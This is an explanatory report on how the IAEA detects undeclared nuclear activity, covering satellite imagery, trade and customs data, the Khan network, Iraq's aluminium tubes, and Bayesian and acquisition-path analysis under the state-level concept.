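This explanation is fairly plausible, partly because people who are hiding a weapons programme do not normally publish their experiments under their own names. The scientists seem not to have thought of their work as secret, while the officials who wrote the declarations seem not to have known about it or not to have thought it counted. In 2004 Egypt told the IAEA that its atomic energy authority lacked the means to control all nuclear work in the country. After a presidential decree in 2006 gave the authority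 more power, regulators searched the whole country and found further undocumented items, according to TradeArabia's *Enriched uranium traces found in Egypt*. The IAEA eventually judged Egypt's statements consistent with its own findings and had no questions left.

The method worked even in a state that had no Additional Protocol. The publications gave the agency a specific question that Egypt had to answer under its ordinary safeguards agreement. But this was an easy case, because the same search would have found much less if the government had told its scientists not to publish.

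### What satellites can see

Governments find it harder to keep a building secret than a scientific paper. The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a car from a lorry. Analysts can see foundations and fences, count ventilation units, follow a new power line, and measure a building to compare it with the site map the state has declared. Because satellite operators keep old images, analysts can also find out when construction began, even if nobody was interested in the place at the time.

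Radar satellites can see through cloud and in the dark, unlike ordinary cameras, because they send out their own signal and measure the echo. Thermal sensors detect heat, such as that from warm water flowing out of a reactor into a river. Other sensors measure many separate colours of light, including some that people cannot see, and can help to distinguish different kinds of mine waste. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency already uses radar images and satellites that return to the same place often.

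The main limitation of satellite images is that they do not show what is under a roof. A centrifuge plant needs much less electricity than the older enrichment methods and can look like a warehouse. Even a reactor can be disguised, as Syria's was before Israel destroyed it in 2007. Images also do not show how enriched the uranium in a container is, or whether the container is empty. Satellite surveys of data centres face a similar problem.

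The tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, are a recent example. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) said that commercial satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The agency could not tell from the images whether the vehicles were moving uranium or bringing in concrete, so in February 2026 it asked Iran to let inspectors in to check the uranium. That same month, all its inspection work in Iran stopped, as the Director General told the Board in June (IAEA (2026)). Satellites can still photograph the entrance, but inspectors would have to go inside to count the uranium.

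Analysts can learn more from satellite images by combining them with physics models. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Completes Multi-year VERTIC-led Project on Open-Source Assessments* describes a study of a light-water reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea. The researchers combined a computer model of the reactor's core with satellite monitoring. They worked out several plausible ways North Korea could run the reactor, including to make plutonium, and what observers could expect to see in each case.

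A rough calculation for a simpler kind of reactor shows why such work produces a range of estimates. A reactor with natural uranium fuel and a graphite core makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. Suppose that images taken every few weeks suggest that it ran for 200 to 300 days at 20 to 25 megawatts. The low estimate is 20 × 200 × 0.9 = 3,600 grams, and the high one is 25 × 300 × 0.9 = 6,750 grams. More frequent images would narrow the range of days more than the range of power, because a plume of steam shows that a reactor is running more clearly than it shows the power level.

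The agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to a video cited in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That is about 15 for each of the 191 states where it carried out inspections. If each image covered 100 square kilometres, together they would cover about a sixth of Iran once. That is enough to monitor places the agency already has reason to watch, but not to search whole countries for unknown ones, so analysts need other information to decide where to look.

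### Lavizan-Shian

Lavizan-Shian was a military research site in Tehran. In June 2004 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published commercial satellite images of it. An image from August 2003 showed a group of large buildings. By March 2004 the buildings were gone, and someone had scraped away much of the soil around them.

Iran said that the defence ministry had to return the land to the city of Tehran after a dispute over it, and that a physics research centre at the site had worked on protection against nuclear attacks and accidents. The images were consistent with the city clearing the land for a new use, but also with an attempt to remove evidence. The missing soil was harder to explain as ordinary demolition.

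Inspectors visited Lavizan-Shian at the end of June 2004 and took samples of soil and plants. The laboratory found no nuclear material in them, but the IAEA warned that the demolition had made any traces very hard to detect. The investigation then moved to people and equipment connected with the research centre. In 2006 the IAEA reported a few particles of highly enriched uranium on equipment linked to the centre. Much later, it concluded that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal at Lavizan-Shian in 2003.

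The images had therefore pointed to a site that mattered, but they could not have shown why. By the time the public saw the empty ground, the best evidence had been gone for months. If the agency had been watching the site in the autumn of 2003, it might have asked for a visit while the buildings were still standing, but it would have needed a reason to choose that compound from the many in Tehran.

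Clearing a site doesn't always hide what happened there. The IAEA's Director General said in June 2025 that Iran had tried to "sanitize" three other locations, which hampered verification. Inspectors had still found uranium particles there, and the agency concluded that the locations had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. A demolition can also draw attention to a site that nobody outside the country had thought about.

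### Machine learning at the agency

The volume of public information has grown much faster than the number of people who can read it, so the agency now uses machine learning for some of the sorting. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) describes models that assess whether an item is relevant, sort it by subject and look for changes between satellite images. Such models typically learn from examples that people have labelled. A model trained on thousands of articles marked "relevant" or "not relevant" can score new ones, and an analyst can then read the highest-scoring articles first.

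In the year to June 2025, the IAEA worked to increase the number of automatically collected items that analysts confirm as relevant. It also expanded the alerts that staff receive between regular country evaluations and introduced a chatbot, mainly for administrative work. The chatbot's language model runs on the agency's own computers without an internet connection, to protect confidential information. Even a harmless-looking question to an outside service could reveal which country or factory the agency was worried about.

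In January 2025 the agency held a workshop with 30 outside AI experts. The IAEA's summary of the discussions, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), says that AI already helps to find and prioritise open-source information but cannot replace analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions, partly because language models sometimes give convincing but false answers. Participants suggested having models cite the source documents behind their answers, and using smaller, more transparent models for tasks such as sorting text. Models have improved a great deal since then, so some of the technical worries may be out of date. Human control matters for more than accuracy, though, because a government facing an accusation will want to hear the evidence from someone who can explain it and take responsibility for it.

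The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) sets out the abilities for which the safeguards department wants outside help. They include processing information in many languages on its isolated internal network, noticing changes in large volumes of data, and making better use of radar and thermal images. Two new projects are meant to support this work. "SGAi" is supposed to find good uses for AI and set rules for them, and "SGLake" is supposed to bring data from separate systems onto a single platform. The agency's regular budget pays for inspections, but improvements like these depend heavily on voluntary contributions from member states, so a lack of money can limit how much public information the agency is able to analyse.

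### Errors, deception and silence

Public information can be wrong by accident or on purpose. Reporters confuse one uranium compound with another, and a mistake in one story can spread to dozens. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, warns that false information could compromise open-source analysis, including analysis of scientific literature. Generative AI has made fake papers, photographs and recordings easier to produce.

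A government could use such fakes to accuse a rival of having a secret plant, or to hide its own real papers among many misleading ones. The agency's main defence is to compare different kinds of evidence. Barletta and colleagues describe how evaluators check open sources against inspection reports, accounting records, environmental samples and satellite images. A newspaper story is easy to invent, but it is much harder to fake matching evidence in a satellite image and in dust from the building's floor. The state also gets a chance to answer, and if the story is false, it can show inspectors an ordinary factory.

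These checks work better against false alarms than against missing information. There is more to find about countries with a lively press, searchable company records and scientists who publish in English than about countries where newspapers print what the government wants and few researchers publish abroad. Language barriers make the problem worse. The IAEA has six official languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), and in 2009 its staff were trying to improve their access to material in others. In 2026, working efficiently across languages is still on the agency's list of needs.

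As a result, finding nothing means different things in different places. Suppose that an analyst initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a country has a secret enrichment plant. If the country is open, a year of searching might have a 60% chance of turning up some sign of a real plant. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the analyst's estimate to

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 2%.

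In a closed country, the same search might have only a 10% chance of finding a sign, so finding nothing would lower the estimate only from 5% to about 4.5%. These figures leave out false alarms. An analyst who gave finding nothing the same weight in both countries would be too suspicious of the open country or too relaxed about the closed one.

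## Trade and procurement data

A government that controls its newspapers and scientists may still have to buy things abroad. Few countries make all the vacuum pumps, special metals and measuring instruments that a nuclear programme needs, and the seller is often in a more open country than the buyer. The IAEA studies trade because it expects such purchases to leave traces, as Tarvainen, then head of its trade analysis unit, explained in *Unfair Trade* (2009).

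### Four kinds of data

The agency learns about purchases from export declarations under the Additional Protocol, voluntary reports by governments, enquiries that companies have received, and customs statistics.

| Data | Supplier | Detail | Timing | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export declarations | Exporting states with a protocol | Item, quantity, date and intended place of use | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter | Dual-use goods; sales the government does not know about |
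| Voluntary reports | Governments that choose to help | Varies; may include refused export licences | Irregular | Anything a government prefers to keep to itself |
| Company enquiries | Companies, through their governments | The buyer's original request | Sometimes before any sale | Sellers who ask no questions |
| Customs statistics | National statistical offices | Totals by product, partner country, value and weight | Months later, sometimes over a year | Company names; smuggled or misdescribed goods |

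Export declarations work best for items such as reactor parts, which few companies make and which governments watch closely. The declarations depend on the exporting government knowing what its companies sell, and Tarvainen points out that it may not, especially in free-trade zones with few controls. The protocol's list of items is based on the 1995 version of a list published by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their export controls. Of the 124 states with a protocol in force, 20 submitted no declarations of any kind for 2014, and 17 of those had never submitted one, according to the IAEA (2015).

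Since 1993, the IAEA has invited states to report more nuclear trade than their agreements require. Refused export licences are especially useful because they show what a buyer tried and failed to get. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell each other about refusals so that a refused buyer cannot simply turn to another country, but in 2009 the IAEA did not regularly receive this information.

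Enquiries sent to companies contain the most detail. Suppose an unknown trading company emails a valve manufacturer asking for 200 valves, supposedly for a dairy, that resist uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas used in centrifuges. The manufacturer declines and passes the email to its government, which passes it to the IAEA. The agency now has the specification, the quantity, a contact name and a telephone number, and it can check whether the same number appears in an enquiry to a pump manufacturer in another country. *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* (Marinova, 2014) explains that the IAEA receives the complete original details of such enquiries. Marinova's team also used business directories to survey what each country's manufacturers could make, since a state doesn't need to import what it can produce itself.

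Customs statistics are much cruder, but they cover most of the world and do not depend on anyone becoming suspicious.

### The Khan network and Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and led Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, he and a group of middlemen sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

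Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant and ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges. The middlemen divided the work among workshops in several countries, so no workshop had to make a whole centrifuge. Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, made 14 types of parts under a contract worth about $3.4 million. According to a Malaysian police report from February 2004, the company understood that the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. It sent four consignments there between December 2002 and August 2003.

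In October 2003 German and Italian authorities, acting on intelligence, had the ship *BBC China* diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where they found centrifuge parts in five containers. They missed another container, which reached Libya the following March, after Libya had announced that it was giving up its weapons programme.

This supply chain would have been hard to spot in any of the four kinds of data. Malaysia did not sign an Additional Protocol until November 2005, so it had no duty to declare exports of centrifuge parts, and the story about oil and gas might have misled its officials even if it had. The workshops were willing to sell, so they had no refused orders to report. A few million dollars' worth of machined metal would not have stood out among Malaysia's other exports to Dubai in customs statistics. According to Tarvainen, the IAEA had detected weak indications in Libya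 before 2003 but was unsure whether they were important.

Procurement records became more useful once investigators had exposed part of the network, because one supplier's orders can reveal other customers. In October 2003, Iran told the IAEA that it was giving a full account of its nuclear activities. In January 2004, after further questions from the agency, it acknowledged that it had also received drawings of the same type of advanced centrifuge that Libya had ordered.

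### The trade analysis unit

The network also exposed a weakness in the IAEA's practice of evaluating states one at a time, since Khan's middlemen moved between them. In November 2004 the agency set up a Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit inside the safeguards department to bring together everything it knew about procurement networks. The unit investigated known networks, looked for new ones and kept a permanent record, so that analysts could look up a name from an old case if it reappeared years later.

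The unit still needed information from companies, which had no duty to provide it. The IAEA's staff proposed that the Board ask all member states to volunteer details of exports, refused licences and procurement enquiries. The proposal went to a special committee on strengthening safeguards, which could not agree on any recommendation. Separately, in response to requests from the General Conference, the agency began approaching governments individually in 2006 through a procurement outreach programme. By the end of 2007 it had contacted about 20 of its more than 140 member states, and Tarvainen wrote in 2009 that several were already passing on details of refused licences and companies' enquiries. Companies also had reason to cooperate, because an illegal export could bring penalties of up to $100 million and the loss of their right to export.

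According to the IAEA's annual safeguards reports, states passed on 140 unfulfilled enquiries in 2013, 115 in 2014, 80 in 2015 (IAEA 2016) and 160 in 2019 (IAEA 2020). Even the 2019 figure is only about three a week for the whole world. The figures depend partly on which governments took part and how alert their companies were, so they do not measure how much secret buying was going on. The number of trade analysis reports that the agency's staff wrote for country evaluations grew more steadily, from 50 in 2014 to 147 in 2019.

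Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how analysts now do this work. They compare a state's declarations with trade databases, industry websites and records of the IAEA's own technical assistance, checking whether the quantities, dates, addresses and descriptions agree. They look at uranium and reactor parts regularly, and at items such as lasers, carbon fibre and pressure gauges only in particular cases. If there is a discrepancy, the agency can question the state or send inspectors.

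### What a customs code can show

Importers and exporters describe their goods to customs with codes from the Harmonized System, a classification that most countries use. It has about 5,000 groups of goods, and each extra pair of digits narrows the description. Chapter 26 covers ores, slag and ash, heading 2612 covers uranium and thorium ores, and subheading 2612.10 covers uranium ores alone.

Customs officials designed the system to collect duties and count trade, so most codes don't record the qualities that matter for a centrifuge. Code 7608.20, for example, covers aluminium alloy tubes regardless of strength or precision, so a tube strong enough for a centrifuge rotor has the same code as one for a tent pole or a greenhouse. AI chips pose a similar problem, since code 8542.31 covers processors of every kind, including those in washing machines.

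The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which also builds software to help the IAEA match controlled items to customs codes, has tried to work out which codes are worth watching. Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas*, estimated the chance that trade under a given code is relevant to nuclear work:

P(nuclear | code) = P(controlled | code) × P(nuclear | controlled)

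The first term on the right is the share of trade under the code that meets a specification on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists. The second is the share of such goods that would go to nuclear uses. Suppose 1% of the metal powder traded under a code meets the specification and 10% of such powder goes to nuclear uses. The product is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so an analyst who investigated every shipment would waste 999 of every 1,000 investigations. For uranium ore, both terms are close to 1.

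Experts estimated only the order of magnitude of each term in the formula. The formula also leaves out goods that fall just short of a control specification, which a secret programme might buy for that reason. But it was good enough to discard most codes, and the atlas kept 17 commodities. Uranium ore and reactor parts are rated highest for relevance, heavy water high, and nickel powder and tungsten articles low. Machinery for separating isotopes is rated only medium, although its code sounds the most alarming, and a smuggler would be unlikely to declare it under that code anyway.

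The atlas also compares countries using a ratio called revealed comparative advantage. If zirconium, a metal used to encase reactor fuel, makes up 0.02% of a country's imports but 0.005% of world trade, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.005 = 4. The country imports four times its expected share, which may mean it has reactors or a large chemical industry. If it has declared neither reactors nor plans for any, an analyst has a reason to find out who is buying the metal.

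### Comparing both ends of a trade

Customs statistics have one built-in check, because the exporting and importing countries normally record the same shipment separately. Comparing the two is called mirror statistics. Suppose state A reports that it exported 40 tonnes of zirconium to state B in 2025, while B reports importing only 25 tonnes from A. Monthly figures show that some shipments crossed the new year at sea:

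| | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| A's reported exports to B in 2025 | 40 |
| Left A in 2024, reached B in 2025 | + 2 |
| Left A in 2025, reached B in 2026 | − 6 |
| Imports B should have recorded in 2025 | 36 |
| Imports B did record | 25 |
| Remaining gap | 11 |

The analyst then learns that B's customs office recorded 8 tonnes of zirconium tubes as parts of a heat exchanger, under a different code. The remaining 3 tonnes may have entered a free-trade zone that B excludes from its statistics, and then gone to a third country. Three tonnes of zirconium could line equipment in a chemical plant or encase the fuel of a small reactor. The analyst would need the buyer's name to tell which, because the statistics don't include enough information.

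Gaps can have several other innocent causes:

- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually do not, so weights are often easier to compare.
- The exporter may name the country where it thinks the goods are going, while the importer names the country where someone made them. Goods that pass through a large port can then appear under the wrong partner.
- A statistical office may withhold a figure that would reveal one company's business.
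- Clerks mistype quantities or confuse kilograms with tonnes.

Gaps between export and import figures have so many ordinary explanations that most will have nothing to do with smuggling. Matching figures are not very reassuring either. If a seller labels centrifuge parts as oil equipment, both customs offices may copy the false label from the same invoice, and their records will agree.

Analysts also need to know how the data was processed before they received it. The JRC's atlas uses figures that a French research institute has already adjusted to reconcile importers' and exporters' reports. *Commodity and country-based views* (Versino, Heine and colleagues, 2026) follows the same practice for the newest edition. The adjustment gives a better picture of world trade but removes the discrepancies that mirror statistics are meant to find, so analysts looking for a hidden shipment need the original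 reports. Those reports are also useful when one side publishes nothing. For example, many of North Korea's trading partners send their trade figures to the United Nations, although North Korea does not.

### Iran's Physics Research Centre

Company records can identify the buyer that customs statistics leave out. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), which published the images of Lavizan-Shian, also obtained about 1,600 telexes from the Physics Research Centre, which had been located there. The telexes, typed messages that businesses sent over a network similar to the telephone system, dated from the late 1980s and early 1990s and concerned the centre's purchases abroad.

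Albright and Brannan's *The Physics Research Center Telexes* reports that the centre was looking for equipment for centrifuges, uranium conversion and heavy water production. It often ordered through Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which gave suppliers an educational reason for the purchase. The payments revealed more about who was buying. When one European supplier could not get its money from an Iranian bank's Frankfurt branch, the branch sent its questions to the centre's telex number instead of the university's. In another case, a company refused to quote a price after the buyer stated or implied that the items were for nuclear research and uranium enrichment.

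The centre also placed orders under other names. It ordered ceramic balls, which have many uses in the chemical industry, in the name of Kala Naft, an oil-equipment company. In *Telexes*, Albright and Brannan thought the company itself was probably not involved. Smugglers of AI chips also hide the real customer behind a more acceptable one.

Albright and Brannan conclude that the centre ran a secret military nuclear programme meant to lay the basis for nuclear weapons. They also argue that Ali Akbar Salehi, who headed Sharif University at the time and later became foreign minister, knew about the purchases. In 1991 he signed a letter assuring a supplier that its goods were for teaching and research. Israel Hayom reported that Iran's mission to the United Nations denied he had been involved in anything illicit.

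Global Issues' *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme* (2014) disputes the wider conclusion. The article points out that all the goods that interested intelligence agencies were dual-use, and that analysts became suspicious because of the telex number of a centre that had contracts with the military. This is a reasonable objection to inferring a weapons programme from a list of purchases. In February 2008 the IAEA found Iran's answers about some of the equipment not inconsistent with the uses Iran had stated, although it went on asking about the centre's role. One of the centre's purchases was a set of machines that measure radioactivity inside a person's body, which its stated purpose of protection against nuclear attacks and accidents would explain quite well.

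But it would not explain centrifuge equipment or heavy water technology. The telexes are strong evidence that a military-linked centre hid its purchases behind a university and was interested in many stages of the nuclear fuel cycle, but weaker evidence of what the centre meant to do with the results. The IAEA needed other documents, interviews and samples to judge that. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop the means for a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003.

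The telexes also show that a buyer can adapt quickly. After international media reported in 1993 that Sharif University was buying for a secret centrifuge programme, the centre used the university's name less. Publicity can stop a front from working, but the buyer also learns that it needs another one.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. Jordanian authorities seized a shipment that summer. The tubes were 81 millimetres wide and 900 millimetres long, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. The only dispute was over what Iraq wanted them for.

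The CIA believed that Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for centrifuge rotors. Strong aluminium tubes wider than 75 millimetres were on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods. Iraq had also specified the dimensions very precisely, and it was buying through intermediaries. Most American intelligence agencies accepted the CIA's view in a joint assessment in October 2002. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, noting the huge number of tubes and how little Iraq had done to hide the orders. Iraq said they were for the bodies of 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

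Secrecy did little to distinguish between the two explanations. Security Council resolutions banned Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, so it had a reason to use intermediaries even if it wanted the tubes only for rockets. The tubes' precise dimensions seemed to be better evidence. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council on 5 February 2003 that their precision far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets.

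IAEA inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could look for evidence that would favor one explanation over the other. If the tubes were for rockets, Iraq should have had an established rocket project that used tubes of this size. Inspectors visited the factories, interviewed the engineers and collected samples, design documents, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings. Iraq had been trying to copy an imported rocket since the 1980s.

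The documents also showed why the specifications were so precise. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that Iraqi engineers had set the original dimensions before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies worked badly, and the project stalled for long periods. Several committees tried to revive it, and each changed the specifications. Engineers who do not know why a rocket fails may well ask for tighter tolerances than the design needs.

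If the tubes were for centrifuges, they should have been suitable for that use, and Iraq should have been collecting the other parts. The tubes' walls were about three times as thick as those of a rotor of that kind would normally be, which adds weight without letting the rotor spin faster. Iraq's earlier centrifuge programme had moved on to wider rotors of special steel and carbon fibre, so these tubes would have been a step backwards. The IAEA also checked Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength magnets, which centrifuges need, and found no link to a centrifuge programme. ElBaradei said the tubes were not likely to be for centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges. He added that the investigation was continuing.

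Inspectors reached this answer in a little over three months, but the Security Council had given them exceptional powers to enter any site in Iraq, demand documents and interview anyone they chose. Under an Additional Protocol, the agency could have asked Iraq about the tubes and requested a visit to the rocket factory, but Iraq could more easily have refused or delayed.

The American-led invasion began on 20 March 2003, thirteen days after ElBaradei's statement. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States then sent to search the country for banned weapons, reported in 2004 that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

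## The state-level concept: how the evidence becomes a conclusion about a country

The IAEA combines many kinds of evidence about every country under safeguards, as inspectors did to explain Iraq's aluminium tubes. Each year it has to draw a conclusion of a sentence or two about each country from accounting reports, samples, satellite images, scientific papers and trade records. Since 2004 it has called its approach the state-level concept. Staff plan safeguards and judge the results by looking at all of a state's nuclear activities together, instead of one plant at a time.

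The older approach relied on the Safeguards Criteria, a checklist from the 1980s that set how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of plant. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) acknowledges that inspectors came to focus more on completing the listed activities than on what those activities were meant to detect. The checklist was also built around declared plants, so it gave inspectors little help with hidden ones.

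### The Physical Model

Analysts can only recognise a hidden plant if they know what one would look like from outside. For this they use the Physical Model, an internal IAEA reference work with a separate volume for each major step of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as conversion, enrichment or reprocessing. *Updating the Physical Model for Open Source Analysis* (Feldman and Reed, 2017) explains that staff also use it to map a state's activities and link them to indicators. An indicator is an observable item, purchase, publication or activity that makes it more likely that a state has a particular programme.

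The model grades indicators as strong, medium or weak. A strong indicator almost never appears without the activity in question, and a weak one appears for many other reasons too. Here is how the grades might apply to centrifuge enrichment (the examples are illustrative and not taken from the model):

| Grade | Indicator | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Rotor tubes made to a centrifuge design | Almost none |
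| Medium | Devices that run electric motors at very high speed | Some machine tools and compressors |
| Weak | Vacuum pumps | Food packaging, chip making, university laboratories |

An indicator's grade applies to one activity at a time. Krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when workers cut up used reactor fuel, is a strong indicator of reprocessing but irrelevant to enrichment.

Experts wrote most of the IAEA's physical model in the late 1990s and revised only part of it about ten years later, when the agency had far less open-source material than it has now. A paper also called *The Physical Model* proposes reorganising it around the phases of a plant's life, because analysts have different sources in each phase. They can look for purchases, recruitment and construction before a plant starts up, and also for waste, heat and particles once it is running.

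### What two weak indicators add up to

A strong indicator can justify an inquiry by itself, but analysts mostly find weak ones. They can combine these with Bayes' rule, which is simplest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 2% belief that a country has a secret centrifuge programme. The odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or 1 to 49. The analyst then learns that a local company has bought high-speed motor controls. If 40% of countries with a secret programme would show such a purchase, and 10% of similar countries without one, the purchase multiplies the odds by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. Next, the analyst finds that local engineers have published papers on bearings for fast-spinning machines. If the figures for this are 30% and 10%, the papers multiply the odds by 3:

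(1/49) × 4 × 3 = 12/49, which is a probability of 12/61, or about 20%.

The analyst now thinks a secret programme is ten times more likely than before, but the probability is only 20%. It would make sense to ask the government a question, but not to accuse it of anything.

The multiplication is valid only if the two indicators are independent in both kinds of country. Suppose a new compressor factory could explain both the purchase of motor controls and the papers. An analyst who already knows about the purchase should then find the papers less surprising, so the papers might multiply the odds by only 1.2. The odds would then be 4.8 to 49, a probability of about 9%.

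The analyst also has to count the indicators that a search fails to find. Suppose half of all secret programmes would leave some trace of special steel for rotors, compared with 5% of innocent countries. Finding no trace multiplies the odds of a secret programme by 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, which lowers the probability from the original 20% to about 12%. An analyst who checks hundreds of weak indicators will find some of them in any industrial country, so counting only the ones that are present can be very misleading.

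### The evaluation group

The IAEA has a separate state evaluation group for every state with a safeguards agreement in force. The agency's country officer leads the group, which is made up of safeguards staff and includes people with expertise in that state's fuel cycle.

States' own reports and the agency's inspections supply the great majority of the information the groups review. In 2014 the IAEA was receiving about 700,000 accounting entries and some 2,100 Additional Protocol declarations a year. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua. Open sources and other governments supply only a small part of the information, though that part can raise the important question.

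Specialists first check whether each piece of information is sound. If two states have declared a joint research project, their descriptions should agree. A state's declared stock of depleted uranium should be consistent with the IAEA's directory of radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines use depleted uranium as shielding. If a sample contains unexpected particles, staff check for a mislabelled bag or laboratory contamination before contacting the state.

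The group then considers whether everything it knows about the country fits together. A team that has worked on one country for years may become attached to its first theory, so reviewers from the group's own division, a departmental committee and a quality-control section go over its report. These reviewers all work in the safeguards department, but outside auditors periodically check the department's procedures.

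### Acquisition paths and technical objectives

The group also decides what to look for next, using acquisition path analysis. It lists the technically plausible ways the state could obtain material for a bomb and breaks each one into steps. In *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (2014), agency staff describe this as joint work by the whole group.

The IAEA gives the example of a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, shape it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor and extract the plutonium at a secret site. The group sets a technical objective for each step:

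1. detect diversion from the conversion plant;
2. detect the making of undeclared targets;
3. detect misuse of the reactor;
4. detect undeclared reprocessing.

Accountancy is the obvious way to detect the diversion, and inspecting the reactor is the obvious way to detect its misuse. For the two secret sites, the agency needs open sources, trade data and, where the state has an Additional Protocol, complementary access. Inspectors can expose the whole path if they reliably detect any one step.

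The analysis stops once the state has suitable material and does not cover building the weapon. It also does not consider whether the government wants a weapon, so a close ally of the United States gets the same kind of analysis as Iran. An AI inspectorate could similarly list paths such as smuggling chips or stealing a finished model.

The group cannot give every objective the same attention, so it prioritizes steps close to weapons-usable material, steps that appear in several paths and steps the agency has a realistic chance of detecting. The last criterion is a sensible way to spend a budget, but it is risky because a state that wants to cheat will prefer the steps that are hardest for the agency to detect.

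### Three paths for an invented state

A hypothetical state has a power reactor, a small research reactor and its own uranium ore, and has declared no enrichment or reprocessing plant. The table gives three paths by which it could get material for a bomb. All figures are illustrative, and each percentage is the chance that a measure exposes the path before the state completes it.

| Path | Duration | First measure | Second measure | Combined chance |
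|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert used fuel from the power reactor and reprocess it secretly | 12 months | Seals, cameras and inspections: 90% | Environmental samples: 30% | 93% |
| Irradiate undeclared uranium in the research reactor and reprocess it secretly | 30 months | Reactor inspections: 50% | Environmental samples: 30% | 65% |
| Convert and enrich local uranium in hidden plants | 60 months | Trade data: 40% | Satellite images: 30% | 58% |

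The state escapes detection only if both measures fail. If they are independent, the combined chance of detection is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

For the hidden enrichment plant, the combined chance of detection is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%. A third independent measure with a 20% chance of detection, such as reading scientific papers, would raise it to 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 66%. Several mediocre measures together can therefore be as effective as one good one, which is a large part of the case for using so many kinds of evidence.

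But trade data and satellite images are unlikely to be independent, because analysts may learn where to point a satellite from a delivery address in a purchase record. Suppose the images expose the plant about two times in three when trade data has supplied an address, but only one time in twenty when it has not. Images still succeed 30% of the time overall. But when the trade data fails, the images nearly always fail too, and the combined chance is only

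1 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.43.

If analysts used satellite images only to check places they had found through trade data, the images would add nothing to the 40%. They would still help confirm what the plant was, which matters when the agency has to persuade governments.

Detection also has to come early enough to give governments some time to react. If the 43% chance of finding the plant over five years comes from an equal chance each year, about 10.6%, then the chance of finding it at least a year before the state has its material is 1 − 0.894⁴, or about 36%. The diversion path is much shorter, so inspectors have to check the used fuel often enough to catch a diversion in time.

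For declared plants, the IAEA has long used numbers of this kind. The Safeguards Criteria set detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. In 2014 the agency planned to describe its effort against undeclared activities only "in more general terms". This was probably wise, because it can estimate how well a seal or a measurement works from hundreds of inspections, but it knows of very few secret plants it could use to estimate how well newspapers and trade records work.

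The IAEA has since tried to make the planning more uniform. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software that evaluation groups use to list paths and apply standard coverage goals to them. The program assigns a performance target to each step so that the whole path meets its goal, and then gives the minimum frequency and intensity of checks. If the goal for a five-year path were 50%, a planner who wrongly treated the two measures as independent would calculate 58% for the invented state's hidden enrichment path and conclude that the agency was already doing enough. Accounting for the dependence between the measures gives 43%, which misses the goal.

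### Graphs and games

Researchers outside the agency have proposed more mathematical versions of path analysis. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a procedure that different analysts should be able to repeat. The paper represents the fuel cycle as a directed graph, in which each point is a form of material, such as natural uranium or separated plutonium, and each arrow is a process that turns one form into another. The state might carry out a process by misusing a declared plant or building a secret one, and it might import some material without reporting it. Software then finds every route to weapons-usable material.

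The number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of steps. If there are four steps and the state can do each in three ways, there are 3⁴ = 81 paths, and a group working by hand could easily miss some. Some fuel cycles also contain loops, for instance when a state makes recovered plutonium into new reactor fuel. Mummah (2025) presents Trailmap, a program that can find paths with and without loops.

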